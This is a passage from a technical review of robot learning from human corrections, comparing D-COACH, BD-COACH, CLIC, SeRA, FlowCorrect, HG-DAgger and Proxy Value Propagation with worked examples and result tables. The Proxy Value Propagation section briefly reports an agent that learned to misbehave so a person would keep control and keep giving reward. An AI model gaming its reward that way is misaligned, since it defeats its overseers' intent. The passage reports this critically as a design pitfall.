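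The evaluative method also called Deep COACH has the same shortage of human data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* likewise pre-trains an encoder and limits the trainable part of the policy to two layers of at most 30 units each.

Pérez-Dattari and colleagues tested D-COACH on a simulated cart-pole, a simulated racing car seen from above and a real Duckiebot. Ten people taught the simulated agents after about five minutes of practice in each environment, and the researchers averaged the resulting learning curves. They also averaged 30 runs with a simulated teacher. The plots show reward against time instead of episodes because episode length depends on how good the policy is.

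#### With and without the buffer

In both simulated tasks, D-COACH learned more with a buffer when 20% of the signals were wrong than without a buffer when every signal was right. The program made a signal wrong by reversing at least one dimension of h, so a wrong signal to the car could still be right about two of its three controls. In the cart-pole task, h had only one dimension, so a wrong signal was always completely wrong.

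This is strong evidence for training more than once on each correction, but weaker evidence for keeping old corrections in memory. Without the buffer, the agent took only one gradient step per correction, at a learning rate of 0.0003, whereas with the buffer it trained on the same correction dozens of times. Part of the gap may simply come from more training. An agent that took 50 steps on each new correction and then discarded it would have been a useful comparison.

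#### Against a reward-driven learner

On the cart-pole task, both D-COACH and the original COACH learned far faster than DDPG. With the simulated teacher, D-COACH also beat the original COACH. D-COACH did worse with people than with the simulated teacher. The researchers attributed this to human mistakes and to the simplicity of the simulated teacher, which made none. The learning rates also differed (0.003 with people and 0.0003 with the simulated teacher), which may have affected the comparison.

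D-COACH's best-known result is from car racing, where an experienced teacher trained one policy for about 75 minutes. The policy averaged 903 points over 20 evaluations of 100 random tracks each, just above the 900 usually required to solve the task. Individual evaluations ranged from 895 to 909, so the same policy could pass or fail depending on the tracks. Its average was about level with the best published reward-driven result the researchers listed, 906 from a method that first learned a model of the game. DQN scored 343, and two versions of A3C scored 591 and 652. The teacher had much more experience than the ten participants, though, so a newcomer shouldn't expect to reach 903.

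Comparing D-COACH with DDPG is fair for a physical robot but rather unfair in a simulator. In the 2019 driving experiments, DDPG made no noticeable progress in 20 minutes. At the 20.5 frames per second of the 2018 car-racing simulation, 20 minutes is about 25,000 time steps, and DDPG can require millions. A million steps would take more than 13 hours at that speed, which is an obstacle on a robot, but a simulator can run faster than real time. D-COACH also had a teacher who already knew roughly how to drive, while DDPG had only the score.

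On the real Duckiebot, the researchers trained one policy that could use both lanes and another that had to stay in the right lane. An episode ended after 30 seconds or when the robot left the permitted area. Both policies learned quickly from the onboard camera, and the robot drove faster when it could use both lanes.

### Learning the image features during teaching

Pre-training the encoder requires a recording session, which by 2019 the researchers were describing as a set of demonstrations. A teacher who can't do the task may be unable to give these. The encoder may also work poorly on anything that wasn't in the recordings.

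Their enhanced version, also from 2019, drops the recording session and learns the encoding while the person teaches. The policy and the autoencoder share convolutional layers, which now learn from two losses: the difference between the policy's action and the label, and the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. The autoencoder trains only on images from moments when the teacher gave a correction. The researchers argue that the policy most needs to tell images apart in these situations.

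The two losses can conflict. The policy may still make large errors after the encoder has learned to represent the images well, and gradient steps to reduce those errors could damage the encoding. Before training on each batch of images, the program therefore checks whether the autoencoder's error is above a threshold ε. If it is, the program trains the encoder. If not, it freezes the convolutional layers, and the corrections change only the later layers. When the car reaches an unfamiliar part of the track, the error rises and the program unfreezes the encoder.

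The researchers compared this method with two simpler variants, averaging 30 runs of each with a simulated teacher.

| Variant | Car racing | Simulated Duckiebot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both losses, with freezing | Best | Good |
| Both losses, never freezing | Started to unlearn after 10 minutes | No noticeable difference |
| Policy loss only | Less than half the full method's score after 20 minutes | Caught up after 17 minutes, but about five times slower to reach 95% of its final level |

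The autoencoder clearly helps in both tasks. The case for freezing rests on car racing alone.

#### How much of the teacher's time it saves

Ten people aged 20 to 27 then taught both driving tasks with the arrow keys, for 20 minutes each. To reach a given level of performance, the enhanced version needed about 45% less of their time than the 2018 version in car racing and over 80% less in the Duckiebot simulation.

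Almost all of this saving comes from skipping the recording session, which took longer than the enhanced version needed to reach its highest level. Once the older version had its encoder, the two versions learned at nearly the same speed. The percentages would therefore be smaller if a shorter recording session were enough to train a good encoder. They also leave out the computing time the enhanced version saves by skipping pre-training.

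With real robots, an experienced teacher trained a Duckiebot from scratch in six minutes, and a robot arm learned to push an object, and to follow one, within 20 minutes.

#### When one image isn't enough

A single image doesn't show how fast a car is moving or anything outside the camera's view. The 2020 follow-up adds a memory to the network and trains the network to predict the next image. This prediction task uses every time step, including those when the teacher gives no correction, so the network gets much more data than the corrections alone provide.

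One test of D-COACH hid the bottom half of the car-racing image, so the car could not see its exact position on the track. With DAgger's best score set to 1, D-COACH scored 0.97 with the full network, 0.76 without memory and 0.68 when it had to learn everything from corrections. DAgger scored 0.96 in that last condition because its teacher supplied the right action at every time step. D-COACH receives only occasional directions, which carry so little information that it depends much more on other ways of learning the features.

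Perez-Dattari and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to pick out oranges on a conveyor belt and avoid pears. The camera captured each fruit about 1.5 seconds before it came within the arm's reach, so the arm had to act on earlier images. On average over five runs, the arm avoided every pear after 20 minutes of teaching and reached about 80% of the oranges after 50 minutes.

### Simulated teachers that D-COACH had trained

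The simulated teachers in the 2018 and 2019 experiments were policies that a person had already trained with D-COACH. This makes variants easier to compare, because every variant gets the same teacher and fatigue doesn't affect its feedback. But D-COACH had already learned the behaviour, so these runs can't reveal tasks that it is unable to learn. The learning curves also leave out the time the person spent training the simulated teacher.

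These teachers corrected 60% of time steps at the start, which is about 12 corrections a second in car racing, and about 40% after 20 minutes. A person could match that rate by holding down a key, but couldn't reconsider the steering, acceleration and brake separately in every frame.

*From Action Labels to Sets* used scripted experts to give relative corrections on four simulated manipulation tasks. An improved version of D-COACH succeeded in 39% of attempts on average, ranging from 12% at lifting an object with two arms to 69% at picking up a can. The paper's own method, which treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions, averaged 93% with the same kind of feedback.

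## Reusing old corrections after the policy has changed

Suppose the cart pushes with a force of 0.2, the right force is 0.5 and e is 0.1. The teacher presses "more", and D-COACH stores the label 0.3. Further corrections bring the policy up to 0.5, but the old label is still in the buffer, and every replay of it pulls the force back towards 0.3. The teacher was right to press "more" when the force was 0.2, but that correction has become a *stale correction*, one that was right for an earlier policy but is wrong for the current one.

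Stale labels also slow the policy down on its way to the target. Assume that every correction applies to the same state and that the network fits its stored labels perfectly, so it outputs their average. The first "more" raises the force to 0.3. The second stores 0.4, and the average is 0.35. The third stores 0.45, and the average is 0.383. After n corrections, the force has risen by

e(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

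Reaching 0.5 therefore takes 11 corrections instead of 3, and reaching 0.8 would take 227 instead of 6. If the buffer keeps only the latest K labels for this state, the force eventually rises by 2e/(K + 1) per correction, so it rises faster with a smaller buffer. But a small buffer makes the network forget situations the agent hasn't met recently.

These figures exaggerate the delay, because a real network doesn't fit its labels perfectly and D-COACH's immediate step also helps. Stale labels may partly explain why D-COACH did badly with a small e in López Bosque's tests, since a small e puts each label only slightly ahead of the policy. But buffer size mattered little in those tests, so the direct evidence that stale corrections do harm is weaker than the argument that they do.

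DAgger doesn't have this problem, because its expert would label the state with 0.5 from the start. A relative correction makes sense only together with the action it corrected, but D-COACH discards that action after computing the label. Gaussian Process Coach handles this by overwriting old labels near a new one. Two other methods keep the original action and use it to reinterpret the correction later.

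### Predicting what the teacher would say now

López Bosque called the first of these methods Batch Deep COACH, or BD-COACH. It stores the state, the action and the signal separately, as (s, a, h), and it brings back the feedback model as a neural network, H(s, a). Because the network takes the action as well as the state, it can learn that the teacher says "more" at 0.2 and "less" at 0.7 in the same situation. Training consists of three updates, in this order:

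1. When the teacher corrects an action, the program stores (s, a, h) and takes one gradient step that moves the policy towards a + e·h, as in D-COACH.
2. The program draws a batch of stored triples and trains the feedback model to reduce (H(s, a) − h)².
3. The program draws a batch of stored states, without their old actions and signals. For each state it computes the current policy's action a = π(s) and the predicted signal ĥ = H(s, a), then trains the policy towards a + e·ĥ.

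The first update needs a new correction. The other two also run at regular intervals while the teacher is silent.

Suppose the buffer holds five "more" signals at 0.2 and one "less" signal at 0.7. D-COACH would have stored the label 0.3 five times and 0.6 once, which average 0.35. In BD-COACH, a well-trained H predicts +1 at 0.2 and −1 at 0.7, however often each signal occurred. If its predictions are linear between these points, they cross zero at 0.45, and the policy settles there.

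But the buffer contains no examples of silence. If the teacher said "more" at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and then fell silent at 0.5, every example for that state is a "more". H will probably predict "more" at 0.5 too, and the third update will push the force past the right value until the teacher says "less". D-COACH makes the opposite error and pulls the force back. Storing silence as h = 0 would help if the teacher were attentive, but H would also learn to predict that whatever the agent did while the teacher was looking away needed no correction.

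#### When the policy learns faster than the feedback model

The original COACH used H's prediction only to set the size of a step. In BD-COACH's third update, H also sets the direction, and the policy moves even if the teacher does nothing. A policy that learns faster than H can therefore follow wrong predictions. For example, if the force has just passed 0.5 and the teacher has started pressing "less", H may still predict "more" there. Each press then lowers the force a little, but the batch updates raise it again until H has learned the new signal.

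López Bosque gave both networks a learning rate of 0.001, but they may still have learned at different speeds, because they had different sizes and the policy's batch step also depends on e. With plain gradient descent, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 makes that step ten times smaller without slowing H. Two-timescale learning would suggest a faster H, since the policy relies on it, but the thesis gives results for only one pair of rates. López Bosque noticed slightly worse performance at the start of training, before H had learned to predict useful signals.

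#### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

López Bosque tested BD-COACH on the same three simulated Meta-World tasks as D-COACH and averaged 20 training runs for each setting. BD-COACH reached similar success rates with all three values of e, including almost 100% on the puck task, and buffer size had no consistent effect.

The clearest difference between D-COACH and BD-COACH appeared when the input was harder to learn from. The agent first received the relative positions of the gripper, object and goal, which take six numbers, and then their absolute positions, which take nine. With absolute positions, D-COACH's success fell by around 20% on all three tasks, while BD-COACH's fell by around 5% on the puck and drawer tasks. Each method kept the e and buffer size that had worked best with relative positions, so retuning might have helped D-COACH.

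BD-COACH didn't generally need fewer corrections than D-COACH. The simulated teacher gave about 30,000 corrections in roughly 15 minutes of simulated time, or more than 30 a second. No person could correct that often, and a teacher who did would quickly fix any overshoot caused by the lack of examples in which the teacher gives no correction.

The tests on a KUKA robot arm used a more realistic number of corrections, which a person gave with a joystick. In one task the arm had to push a box across a table to a marked position. The box turns sideways unless the arm keeps adjusting, and the policy learned to move back and forth behind it. Success averaged 80% after about 35 minutes, and the full hour of training took about 7,300 corrections. In the other task the arm had to push the box, then move around its corner and push from another side to park it between two walls. Training took 40 minutes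 and about 3,400 corrections, and every episode from the 37th on succeeded. The buffer had room for 10,000 corrections, so the program never had to delete any. The tests didn't include D-COACH for comparison, so we can't tell whether keeping every correction improved the results.

### Ruling out actions

CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), the method in *From Action Labels to Sets*, draws a weaker conclusion from the old signal rather than predicting a new signal for the old state. A correction of "more" at a force of 0.2 is good evidence that the right force is above 0.2, but poor evidence that it is 0.3.

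CLIC turns each correction into a *desired action set*, a region of actions consistent with that correction. Let a be the agent's action and a⁺ the action the correction suggests, which is a + e·h for a relative correction. The set must contain a⁺ and exclude a. CLIC also assumes that the set contains at least one right action, though it may contain many wrong ones.

For a relative correction, the simplest set is a *half-space*, which contains every action x that is at least as close to a⁺ as to a:

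‖x − a⁺‖ ≤ ‖x − a‖

With a = 0.2 and a⁺ = 0.3, the set contains every force of 0.25 or more. A policy that outputs 0.5 is already in the set, so replaying the correction doesn't lower the force.

When an action has many dimensions, a single half-space rules out only about half of all actions. CLIC therefore intersects many half-spaces to form an approximate cone that points in the direction of the correction. The tip of the cone is at a + ε(a⁺ − a), where ε is a setting between 0 and 1, and an angle α sets how wide the cone opens. This version of CLIC is called CLIC-Half.

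An absolute correction contains more information, so the set can be smaller. CLIC-Circular uses a ball around the teacher's action:

‖x − a⁺‖ ≤ (1 − ε)‖a⁺ − a‖

If the cart pushes with 0.2, the teacher supplies 0.5 and ε is 0.5, the ball runs from 0.35 to 0.65. If the cart later pushes with 0.6 and the teacher supplies 0.5 again, the ball runs from 0.45 to 0.55. The ball is smaller the second time because the agent's action is closer to the teacher's. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to the teacher's action, and CLIC becomes ordinary imitation.

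#### Narrowing down the cart's force

One set rarely identifies the right action, but several together can. In this example, the right action is to push the cart with a force of 0.5, e is 0.1, and forces range from −1 to 1.

| Force corrected | Signal | a⁺ | Desired set | Intersection so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | More | 0.3 | 0.25 and above | 0.25 to 1 |
| 0.7 | Less | 0.6 | 0.65 and below | 0.25 to 0.65 |
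| 0.4 | More | 0.5 | 0.45 and above | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.6 | Less | 0.5 | 0.55 and below | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The order of the corrections doesn't matter, and none of them contradicts another.

The example works because the teacher never corrects a force that is nearly right. If the cart pushed with 0.47 and the teacher said "more", the set would start at 0.52 and exclude the correct force, 0.5. A smaller e or ε reduces this risk. The simulated experiments avoided it because e was 0.2 and the teacher gave corrections only when the action differed from the teacher's own by more than 0.2.

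The researchers prove that the intersection for a single state shrinks until only right actions remain, under three conditions. The policy must keep giving some probability to actions in the intersection, the teacher must have some chance of correcting any wrong action, and every set must contain a right action. The proof covers states where the right actions form one connected region, and it doesn't give the number of corrections needed. It also assumes repeated corrections in exactly the same state, which hardly ever happen with continuous states. In practice, CLIC relies on the network to generalize each correction to similar states.

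### Training a policy on sets

CLIC never computes the intersection. It trains the policy on one set at a time and lets the policy accumulate their effects. This requires a policy that gives a probability to every action, and CLIC's main versions use an *energy-based model*. A network takes a state and an action and outputs an energy E(s, a), and actions with lower energy are more probable:

π(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z

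where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a policy can favour two separate actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A network that outputs one action might average them and hit the obstacle.

For each stored correction, CLIC samples possible actions from the current policy and raises the weight of those inside the desired set. If the set had a sharp boundary, CLIC would remove the actions outside it and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. The weighted actions form a target distribution, and training moves the policy towards it.

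Suppose the policy chooses between four forces and the teacher says "more" at 0.2, so that the set starts at 0.25.

| Force | Current probability | Target after "more" at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 33% |

The correction doesn't distinguish between 0.5 and 0.8, so 0.5 remains twice as likely. If the policy reaches this target and the teacher then says "less" at 0.8, the new set ends at 0.75. Only 0.5 remains, so replaying the first correction changes nothing.

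The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy is from the target. With a sharp boundary, it equals

−log π(a is in the set)

In the example, it starts at −log 0.3, or about 1.2, and falls to 0 once all the probability is inside the set. In practice, CLIC makes the boundary gradual because a very sharp one was hard for the network to learn.

Keeping the policy's own preferences among the actions in the set is important. A target that gave all sampled actions in the set equal weight did much worse on a task in which a robot places a square nut on a peg, because a set can contain many bad actions.

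#### Exact targets, comparisons and sets

A correction can also serve as a preference between two actions, here 0.3 over 0.2. Methods that learn from pairwise comparisons only require the policy to make the preferred action more probable.

| Use of "more" at 0.2 | What the policy has to do | Effect on a policy centred on 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact target | Output 0.3 | Moves it back towards 0.3 |
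| Pairwise comparison | Make 0.3 more probable than 0.2 | None |
| Desired action set | Choose 0.25 or above | None |

Comparisons also avoid stale targets, but they can leave a flexible policy almost unconstrained. For example, an energy-based policy could choose −0.8 in 97% of cases, 0.3 in 2% and 0.2 in 1%. This policy would satisfy a comparison that prefers 0.3 to 0.2, but it would be useless. Training on the desired set would instead move most of the policy's probability above 0.25.

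This loophole is much smaller for a bell-shaped policy, which can make 0.3 more probable than 0.2 only if its centre is above 0.25. CLIC-Explicit, a version that needs less computation and is meant for tasks with one right way to act, uses this property. Its network outputs a single action, and its loss is zero when that action lies in the cone. With the widest cone and ε = 0.5, CLIC-Explicit becomes an ordinary pairwise method.

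### How CLIC compares with other methods

*From Action Labels to Sets* compares the methods on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, placing a nut on a peg, picking up a can and lifting an object with two arms. Diffusion Policy, a strong imitation method that builds an action by gradually refining random noise, trained on exact targets. Proxy Value Propagation trained an energy-based policy on pairwise comparisons. Each figure is the average success rate over the four tasks, except those for partial feedback, which the researchers tested only on the two-arm task.

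| Feedback | CLIC-Half | CLIC-Circular | Diffusion Policy | Pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate absolute corrections | 95% | 97% | 96% | 11% |
| Absolute corrections with random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% | 4% |
| Absolute corrections turned 45° off course | 88% | 96% | 30% | 0% |
| Relative corrections | 93% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Partial: one arm corrected at a time | 99% | 92% | 90% | 0% |

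With accurate feedback, sets had little advantage over exact targets. They helped most when the suggested action was wrong or only a step in the right direction. CLIC-Circular failed with relative corrections because its ball around the suggested action can exclude the right action. For example, with a = 0.2, a⁺ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, the ball runs from 0.25 to 0.35, but the right force is 0.5.

The relative corrections in these tests were more informative than key presses because the teacher supplied the exact direction from the agent's action to the right one, in up to 14 dimensions. CLIC-Half used α = 30°, which tolerates directional errors of up to only about 15°. With separate "more" and "less" keys for two dimensions, a person can indicate eight directions, and even the closest may be 22.5° off. A larger α would allow for this error but rule out fewer actions. On the nut task, success fell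 when α was above 120° with accurate feedback, or below 90° when directions were 45° off.

The designer therefore has to know roughly how accurate the teacher is. The researchers used α = 100° for noisy and partial feedback. They also list ε = 1 for CLIC-Circular in those cases, but their formula gives a ball of zero size at that value, so anyone reproducing the results should check the code.

#### A direct comparison with BD-COACH

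The improved D-COACH that averaged 39% in the relative-correction tests was BD-COACH, so these results compare the two remedies directly.

| Task | BD-COACH | CLIC-Explicit | CLIC-Half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the block | 52% | 73% | 85% |
| Placing the nut | 24% | 7% | 94% |
| Picking up the can | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Lifting with two arms | 12% | 92% | 96% |

BD-COACH and CLIC-Explicit both output a single action, so comparing them is the fairest test of how each handles old corrections. CLIC-Explicit did better on three tasks, by a very large margin on the two-arm lift, but worse on the nut task. CLIC-Half did better still, largely because its energy-based policy can represent several good ways to do a task. On the nut task, that ability seems to matter more than how the method handles old corrections.

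#### A less favourable result for CLIC

In *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a different version of the same four tasks, with agents learning from camera images and takeovers. Diffusion Policy planned a sequence of actions at a time, while CLIC chose one action at a time. CLIC averaged 77% with accurate feedback and 61% with noisy feedback, compared with 88% and 71% for Diffusion Policy. CLIC's robustness to noise therefore doesn't guarantee that it will outperform a method that learns from exact targets when that method has a better policy model.

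The same researchers blame the energy-based model, which is hard to train stably. Their new method keeps the sets but uses them to train a diffusion policy. It generates a sequence of actions from the current policy and, at each refinement step, replaces any action outside its set with the teacher's. It then trains the policy on the result. The method averaged 92% with accurate feedback and 87% with noisy feedback. Adding pairwise comparisons to Diffusion Policy instead lowered its averages to 69% and 62%. These experiments used only absolute corrections, so they don't show whether the new method can learn from "more" and "less".

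#### Real robots and computing cost

In the hardest of CLIC's three real-robot tests, a robot arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one, and a person gave absolute corrections. From the most difficult starting positions, CLIC-Half succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, Diffusion Policy in 3, and an energy-based policy trained on exact targets in 1. The other two methods learned offline from data CLIC had collected. CLIC reached a similar final success rate when it also learned offline, so its lead didn't depend on collecting the data itself.

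The other two tests used CLIC-Explicit and had no comparison method. In one, the teacher used relative corrections to train the robot to catch a ball swinging on a string, a movement too fast to demonstrate with the available controls. The teacher could correct the arm or the gripper separately. After 74 minutes of teaching, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts and caught it on the first attempt 40% of the time. In the other test, the robot learned to pour marbles from a bottle into a bowl. The teacher began with absolute corrections and switched to relative ones for fine adjustments, and the success rate reached 90% by episode 41.

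Energy-based policies are slow because the program has to search for a low-energy action at every step. On the nut task, CLIC-Half took 29 milliseconds to choose an action and 201 milliseconds for a training step, compared with 1 and 13 milliseconds for CLIC-Explicit. At these speeds, the 500 training steps after each episode would keep a person waiting for about 100 seconds with CLIC-Half and about 6 with CLIC-Explicit.

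### Learning from the steps nobody corrected

CLIC's developers name two limitations. It learns only when the agent makes mistakes, so it may do little for a policy that starts out fairly good. It also ignores the steps the teacher did not correct, which are most of the steps.

*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) addresses the second limitation for takeovers. Copying the robot's uncorrected actions is risky because a teacher may let a mediocre action pass. The paper's method, SeRA, instead computes what later versions of the policy would do in the same situations. If enough versions agree, SeRA centres a ball in action space on the latest version's action, with the robot's original action on the ball's edge.

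The ball matters because policies can agree and still be wrong. Training on the new actions as exact targets reduced success at picking up a can to 12% in an offline test, compared with nearly 100% for SeRA and for the method that ignored uncorrected steps. On a real tomato-picking task, SeRA succeeded in 80% of 20 trials and the method that ignored uncorrected steps in 40%. A version that only made better use of partly corrected action sequences reached 60%, so relabelling accounts for about half of the improvement.

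### What each method assumes about the teacher

BD-COACH's feedback model has to predict what the teacher would say about actions they never saw, so the teacher's signals should depend consistently on the state and action. CLIC doesn't have to predict the teacher, but it needs every correction to leave a right action in the set. If a teacher keeps saying "more" until the force has slightly overshot, BD-COACH can learn the resulting threshold, which is a little too high, but CLIC can end up with a set that excludes the right force.

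Both methods also assume that the teacher's goal stays the same. Suppose the teacher first wants a force of 0.5 and later decides that 0.7 is better. Their old correction of "less" at 0.6 now conflicts with the new goal, but BD-COACH still trains its feedback model on both the old and new signals, and CLIC keeps pushing the force below 0.55. The small buffer that both methods were meant to replace handles this case better because it soon discards the old correction.

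## Choosing between directions, takeovers and spoken advice

A teacher can correct a robot by indicating a direction, taking over the controls or saying what the robot should do. The best choice depends mainly on the teacher's abilities and on how good the robot's policy already is.

| Form | What the teacher must be able to do | What one signal contains | Equipment | How the learner uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
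| Direction | See which way the action is wrong | A sign for each dimension, sometimes with a size | Keyboard, joystick or hand-held controller | Shifts the action and trains towards the result, or rules out actions on the wrong side |
| Takeover | Do the difficult part of the task with the robot's controls | A complete action at every time step | Steering wheel, 3D mouse or a copy of the robot's arms | Copies the person's actions, or scores them above the robot's |
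| Words | Know the next step, or what to avoid | An instruction or a rule | Microphone or keyboard, plus software that can interpret the words | Acts on the instruction and trains on the result, or rules out actions |

A direction suits a teacher who can see the error but couldn't do the task, or a movement too fast to control by hand. A takeover is better when the error is large or dangerous. If a car is heading for a wall, several presses of "more left" may come too late, but a person with a steering wheel can turn away at once. But a takeover requires skill with the controls as well as knowledge of the task. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites a user study in which people's skill at assembling parts by hand had little to do with their skill at doing it by guiding a robot arm. It also cites evidence that people prefer different mixtures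 of feedback for different tasks, so supporting more than one form may be worthwhile, as CLIC's marble-pouring test did.

Schmittle and colleagues trained a simulated robot car with several kinds of feedback. The car chose among 64 short paths, and a program acted as the teacher. The teacher could name the best path, choose between two paths, or give rough advice such as "avoid doors". Naming one path out of 64 carries 6 bits of information, and choosing between two carries 1. The learner converted each signal into a loss for each path. If the teacher named a path, that path had a loss of 0 and the others 100. After "avoid doors", every path that stayed further from doors than the car's choice had a loss of 0 and the rest had 100. This is similar to CLIC's desired action sets.

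In the house where the teacher wanted to avoid doors, all three kinds of feedback brought the car's error close to zero within 5,000 steps. In two other houses, where the teacher wanted two things, the error levelled off well above zero with all three. The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, the total error after T steps grows no faster than √T/α, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the feedback matches what the teacher wants. Halving α doubles this limit. Rough feedback therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it, although nobody can measure α in practice.

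### Nudging a policy that almost works

Many robot policies fail by a small margin, as when the gripper arrives slightly to one side of the cup and knocks it over. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) repaired such failures with directions. The teacher holds down a button on a virtual reality controller and moves their hand, and the robot's hand shifts by a scaled copy of that movement. When the teacher releases the button, the shift fades. This signal has a size as well as a direction, so it gives the learner more information than a key press, but the teacher never has to steer the whole arm.

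The original policy stays frozen. It builds a sequence of actions from random noise in several small steps, and at each step a network outputs a velocity that moves the unfinished actions closer to their final values. FlowCorrect adds an *adapter*, a set of about 10,000 adjustable weights that changes these velocities. Its training target is

v = (a_corr − x)/τ

where a_corr is the corrected action, x is the unfinished action and τ is the fraction of the process that remains. If the corrected value is 1 and the unfinished value is 0.3 halfway through, the target velocity is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. A second small network, the *gate*, switches the adapter on only in situations like those the teacher corrected.

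The team tested this on a real robot arm with four tasks: placing a cube on a box, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part into a housing. Each original policy had learned from eight demonstrations. For each task, the researchers chose four starting conditions in which the policy usually failed and recorded ten corrected runs in each. There was no reward, but someone had to identify five successful uncorrected runs, which the researchers added to keep the adapter from changing behaviour that already worked.

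| Policy | Successes in the corrected conditions | Success from 30 ordinary starting positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4 of 160 | 50% |
| FlowCorrect | 134 of 160 | 65% |
| FlowCorrect without the gate | 113 of 160 | 54% |
| Original, fully retrained on the same data | 147 of 160 | 58% |

Full retraining fixed more of the failures that the teacher had corrected, while FlowCorrect did better elsewhere. FlowCorrect trained in 30 minutes instead of 53 and used less than a quarter of the graphics memory. Without the five successful runs, the retrained policy's success rate from ordinary positions fell to 37%, below the original policy's.

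FlowCorrect had trouble when two nearby positions needed different corrections. At one of them, the robot placed the cube successfully in only 3 of 10 attempts because the adapter applied the correction meant for the other position. The robot also succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts at pouring with a smaller cup, where the object's shape had changed and not just its position.

### Copying the steps in which a person took over

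The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to treat the person's actions as demonstrations. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in, adds only those actions to the training data. It needs only a record of who was in control, not a reward or a judgement of whether the run succeeded.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) used this method on robots including a two-armed one with a torso and a wheeled base. While the robot works alone, the operator holds a pair of motorised arms that copy its movements. Touching a grip gives the operator control of the whole robot, which doesn't jerk because the motorised arms already match its position. Joysticks control the torso and base. The parts cost about $1,257.

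In each of four rounds, the team collected 25 runs with takeovers, retrained the policy and put it back on the robot. Average success across eight tasks, including making microwave popcorn and packing books, rose from 26% to 94%. Adding 100 ordinary demonstrations instead of the 100 corrected runs raised it to only 58%. The operator's time in control per run fell by 72% between the first round and the last, but somebody still had to watch every run, and the researchers didn't measure that time.

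They also compared four ways of training on corrections in two simulated tasks. A person decided when to step in, but a motion-planning program supplied the movements.

| Training method | Opening a fridge and picking up a radio | Picking and placing strawberries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original policy) | 40% | 53% |
| Copy demonstrations and takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 90% | 93% |
| Copy every step, including the robot's own | 88% | 11% |
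| Copy every step, but sample takeovers more often (SIRIUS) | 72% | 79% |
| Freeze the policy and learn an adjustment to its actions | 20% | 47% |

Copying every step worked almost as well as HG-DAgger on the fridge task but did very badly on the strawberry task, probably because the policy learned to repeat its own mistakes.

The frozen policy with a learned adjustment did worse than the original policy on both tasks, whereas FlowCorrect succeeded with a frozen policy. Ai and colleagues suggest that some of the adjustments were too large to learn. A learned adjustment may therefore work well for correcting near misses but poorly when the policy needs to behave quite differently, although the two studies used different robots and networks.

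Correcting the updated policy in each round beat collecting all 100 runs from the original policy by 10 percentage points on the fridge task and 4 on the strawberry task. The single-batch fridge result varied by about 15 points between evaluations, which weakens the evidence for the 10-point gain.

#### What to do with the robot's own steps

Discarding the robot's own actions wastes most of the data. On the tomato-picking robot, Li and colleagues had 5,700 samples of human correction and 19,200 of the robot working alone. SeRA, their relabelling method, learns from both. The teacher still gives feedback as actions, with a 3D mouse on the real robot, and the method uses no reward.

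Their simulations compare this with simpler options. The figures are averages over five manipulation tasks, with each method collecting its own data.

| Treatment of the robot's own steps | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 88% |
| Copy all of them | 70% |
| Copy those from successful runs | 83% |
| Replace them with later policies' actions (SeRA) | 95% |

Copying only successful runs requires a success signal, yet it did worse than ignoring the robot's steps because a run can succeed despite some poor actions. Removing SeRA's check that later policies agree reduced success at a three-piece assembly task from 99% to 10% in an offline test. The simulated teacher was optimal and always kept control for 32 steps, so results with a human teacher may be worse.

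### Scoring the person's action above the robot's

HG-DAgger learns what the person did but not what the robot was about to do when the person stepped in. Proxy Value Propagation uses both. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, keep the value function Q(s, a) of ordinary reinforcement learning but remove the reward. During a takeover, the program records the person's action and the action the robot would have taken, then trains Q to reduce

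[Q(s, a_person) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_robot) + 1]²

so the person's action gets a value near 1 and the robot's gets a value near −1. For every recorded step, including those the person allowed, it also trains Q to satisfy

Q(s, a) = γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The policy learns to choose actions with high values. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads directly to a state where the person's action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and one ten steps away gets about 0.90. The labels from takeovers thus spread to steps that nobody corrected.

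The robot's last action before a takeover also leads to a state where the person's action is worth 1, so the rule gives it a value of about 0.99 even if it made the takeover necessary. The rule assigns −1 only to the actions that the person overrode.

A seemingly simpler scheme, with a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the robot's, can't be fully applied because reinforcement learning needs to know what happened after each action, and the robot's overridden action never took place. When Peng and colleagues used only the +1, the policy failed to learn the task however much the person helped. The agent could earn the most reward by misbehaving so that the person stayed in control, which is the same kind of problem as Knox and Stone's praise loops.

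The team tested Proxy Value Propagation on grid puzzles, two driving simulators and the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with people using a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel. The method learned faster and performed better than TD3, a standard algorithm that had access to a reward. These results may not hold for precise manipulation, where Proxy Value Propagation did far worse than CLIC.

### Telling the robot what to do next

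Words are most useful when the robot has the necessary skills but doesn't use them at the right time. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that could follow short instructions such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove" but often stalled partway through longer kitchen tasks. Their coach chooses the next step from a list. For a two-step task, it can choose either step or keep the original instruction. A choice among three options carries less than 2 bits of information, but it can start a long sequence of movements that the robot already knows.

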